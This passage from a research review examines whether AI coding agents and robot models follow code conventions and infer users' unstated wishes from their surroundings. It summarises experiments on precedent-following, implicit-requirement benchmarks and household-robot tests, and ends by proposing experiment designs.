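Most of the trials used a small program for managing tasks and projects. It had three files for tasks and three for projects, each of which handled one kind of request, such as creating a task or listing all of them. The agents had to add a file that would fetch a single task. The researchers studied six choices that this left open, including whether to return the task's identification number as a number (1) or as text ("1"), how to name a field, how to report an error and whether to wrap the response in an extra layer. Both options for each choice passed the same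 tests, so only preference or precedent could decide between them.

Zhu and colleagues first removed all six existing files to see what the agents did by default. All four agents preferred the same option in every pair, choosing it in 359 of 360 trials. For example, they returned numbers as numbers and didn't wrap the response. The researchers then restored the files, with all six now using the opposite option, and the agents followed them in 359 of 360 trials.

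In further trials, only some of the files used the second option of each pair, and the rest used the first.

| Files that used the second option | Trials in which the agent used it too |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One of the three task files | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| Two of the three task files | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| All three task files | 347 of 360 (96%) |
| All three project files | 13 of 360 (4%) |

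The agents gave far more weight to the task files, which they were extending, than to equally consistent project files. They had not overlooked the project files. In all 45 trials where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose an identifier format and some project files used text identifiers, it had read those files. In 22 of these trials, it discussed the conflict and still followed the task files.

In all the trials with existing files, the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code. It didn't name the convention, so the agents had to find it and decide which files mattered most when the files disagreed. But they didn't have to infer that anybody wanted them to follow it. The 359 trials show that agents can find a convention and will give up their own default for it. They are much weaker evidence that agents would treat a convention as a sign of what the programmers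 wanted if nobody had mentioned conventions.

Which file the examples were in mattered, as well as how many there were. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose how to name a field, one example in the file that lists tasks led it to use the second option in 11 of 15 trials. Two examples in the files that create and update tasks had no effect in any of 15 trials. With GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples of text identifiers between files changed the result from 0 of 15 to 15 of 15. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect of this kind. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file mattered so much. Perhaps listing tasks is the job most like fetching one, since both read data without changing it, and the agents used that file as a template. A thoughtful programmer might do the same, reasoning that the most similar file is the best guide to what the team would want.

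The researchers also tested how to make agents depart from precedent. All six files used one option, and the researchers varied how the task description requested the other. A written rule that named the other option and gave it priority over the existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. A code snippet that showed the option with no statement about priority succeeded in 38 of 60. With neither, no agent departed from the files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the snippet in all 15 trials with text identifiers, while GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 30 of its trials. The rule did better partly because it contained more information. An agent that sees only a snippet has to infer whether it replaces the convention or is only an example, and the two models apparently interpreted it differently.

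The main results carried over to four real open-source projects in three programming languages. In all 945 successful trials that the researchers could classify, the agents handled errors in the same way as the nearby files. Precedent had a weaker effect on whether the agents wrapped the response. When the nearby files wrapped it, the agents did too in 148 of 210 trials, but in one project Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When the nearby files did not wrap the response, a rule in the instruction file that the agent's software automatically loads raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 of 120.

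### Requirements that nobody states

Besides following conventions, an agent may have to use evidence from its surroundings to notice that a simple request would go wrong. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests this with 205 scenarios, mostly set on a simulated iPhone. In each, the user's short request leaves out something important that the agent can discover by looking around. For instance, a request to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't cover current projects or files with no backup.

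In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's earbuds. The agent has to connect the earbuds and switch the phone to mono, because the phone plays different sound on the left and right. It also has to center the balance, which is set to 0.85, far to the right, and would leave one listener with much quieter sound. Changing to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. It passes only if it gets all of this right.

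Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested sixteen models. The best, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. The weakest passed 4.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. The researchers also examined 156 partly successful attempts by various models. Agents often acted on what they saw first without checking the calendar, the connected devices or the current settings. Some turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

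These scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it, and they rewrote easy scenarios until a model failed. They also didn't let the agents ask the user questions, although asking about the old documents would often be sensible. We would need people's scores on the same scenarios to know how far 48.3% is from what a careful assistant would achieve.

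The earbuds scenario also shows that an agent can pass without inferring why a setting was changed. A phone's audio balance normally sits in the middle, so somebody probably moved it to 0.85, perhaps because they hear less well in one ear. In the published example, the agent noticed that the balance was off-centre and centred it so that both listeners would have equal volume. The scoring required this, but it did not require the agent to ask why the balance had been off-centre or to put it back after the podcast.

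In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models than these sixteen, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as the controller of a simulated household robot in 750 short episodes. The models were generally good at remembering what residents had told them, worse at working out what a resident had seen or heard, and worst when several people wanted different things. In one episode, a small child asks for a blue cup that she thinks contains juice. The robot knows it contains wine, and passes only if it moves the cup, because refusing would leave it within her reach. The robot has to reason from the state of the room to what might happen next, but the residents in these episodes talk and react, so it seldom has to learn what they want from objects alone.

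Slightly older models were also weak at inferring what to do from images. *VisualActBench* (2025) tested 30 of them on choosing actions without detailed instructions. All 30 scored lower in home service and interaction with people than in the other two settings. Many chose safe but useless actions, such as continuing to observe the scene.

### Inferring reasons or copying patterns?

A robot can appear to know what somebody wants because the same kind of scene always came with the same task in its training. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot-control model on camera images without the instructions and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a version that received the instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the objects on the table nearly always indicated the task. A second task with the same objects would show that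 the model had learned to match tasks to scenes, not to infer what its owner wanted.

Two robots that clear desks made sensible choices that may not have depended on such inferences. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), a language model asked questions about each object and the robot took close-up photographs to answer them. The robot threw away a half-eaten banana but left a carefully built Lego sports car intact. The naive utility calculus also implies that the car should stay, because somebody had put effort into it. But the language model's training text presumably included many mentions of people keeping their Lego models. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot removed an empty juice bottle and left a laptop and everything else alone. Its recorded reasoning was that the rules and the camera image identified only the bottle as rubbish. This behaviour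 is safe, but it doesn't require inferring what the owner wants.

Few studies compare current models with people on static scenes. Wu and colleagues made such a comparison with footstep and crumb puzzles, but they tested the older GPT-4. *Time-Reversed Imaging* uses a newer type of model to describe what somebody did in a room from heat and ultraviolet traces. The descriptions led to the best reconstructions when the model had to fill in a fixed form about the interaction, rather than explain its reasoning freely. However, the model doesn't have to infer why the person acted. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) includes questions about people's intentions, but it uses videos rather than static scenes. All 27 of its models did worse than people. Seven of them also answered simpler questions about whether they could recognise something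 they needed to see. Six got between 70.5% and 86.0% of these right, at least 32.5 percentage points more than on the corresponding full questions. Most of these seven models therefore had more difficulty using what they saw than recognising it.

To separate inference from copying, an experiment must keep the scene the same and change the reasons behind it. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) did this with pictures of a player collecting keys to reach a gem behind a locked door. In the basic version, a key opens one door of its own colour. In other versions, a door needs two keys, a key opens every door of its colour, or a key opens only a door of a different colour. A player who picks up a red key may therefore want a different gem under each set of rules, even though the pictures are identical.

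Twenty people judged each version. A system called LIRAS came closer to their judgements than the large models the researchers tried, including OpenAI's o3. LIRAS uses a small language model to translate the rules and pictures into a formal description, then runs Bayesian inverse planning on it. When the researchers kept the description but let the language model guess the answer, the results matched people's judgements less closely. The models are from 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best ones. But the design would still work, and the same idea could apply to rooms where nobody is moving.

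Suppose all the food in a pantry is on the two lowest shelves. In one version, the robot has been told that the owner uses a wheelchair. In the other, it has been told that somebody painted the upper shelves yesterday and that they are now dry. A robot that copies the arrangement will put a new tin on a low shelf both times. One that accounts for the reason behind the arrangement should put it on a low shelf in the first pantry and treat the upper shelves as available in the second.

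A coding version would be easy to run. Suppose three files return identifiers as text, and a note in the project explains that this was for an old mobile app, which the company withdrew last month. The note gives a reason but no instruction, unlike the written rules in the study of precedent, which an agent could obey without inferring anything. An agent that follows reasons should go back to numbers more often after reading the note. The task description would have to omit the request to follow existing conventions, because otherwise an obedient agent would keep using text regardless of what it had inferred.

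Agents that infer wishes should also pay more attention to unusual choices than to ordinary ones. All four coding agents return numbers as numbers by default, so three files that do this may show only that nobody thought about it, whereas three files that convert the numbers to text suggest that somebody had a reason. The counts from the precedent study allow a rough check, because in one of the six pairs the agents already preferred the second option. When a single task file used that option and the other five files used the unusual one, agents returned to their preferred option in 27 of 60 trials. In the remaining pairs, when a single task file used the unusual option, agents followed it in 27 of 60 trials for error handling but in 13 or fewer for each of the other four. These counts give no sign that one deliberate-looking departure influences agents more than one ordinary choice does.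 But the comparison is between different programming decisions, and the agents may have returned to their preferred option because they thought it was better code.

Researchers could also learn more from existing tests by scoring them differently. In one of the ten styles in Collin and Ayub's simulated homes, the householder keeps everything on low and middle surfaces because they can't reach higher ones. APOLLO made the right decision for 29% of this householder's objects, the small model for 31% and ContextSortLM for 22%, while doing nothing would have scored about 25%. These figures count only the exact surface, so a robot that recognised the householder's limited reach but chose the wrong low shelf gets no credit. Counting how often each system put an unfamiliar object anywhere within reach would come closer to measuring whether it had worked out the reason for the arrangement.
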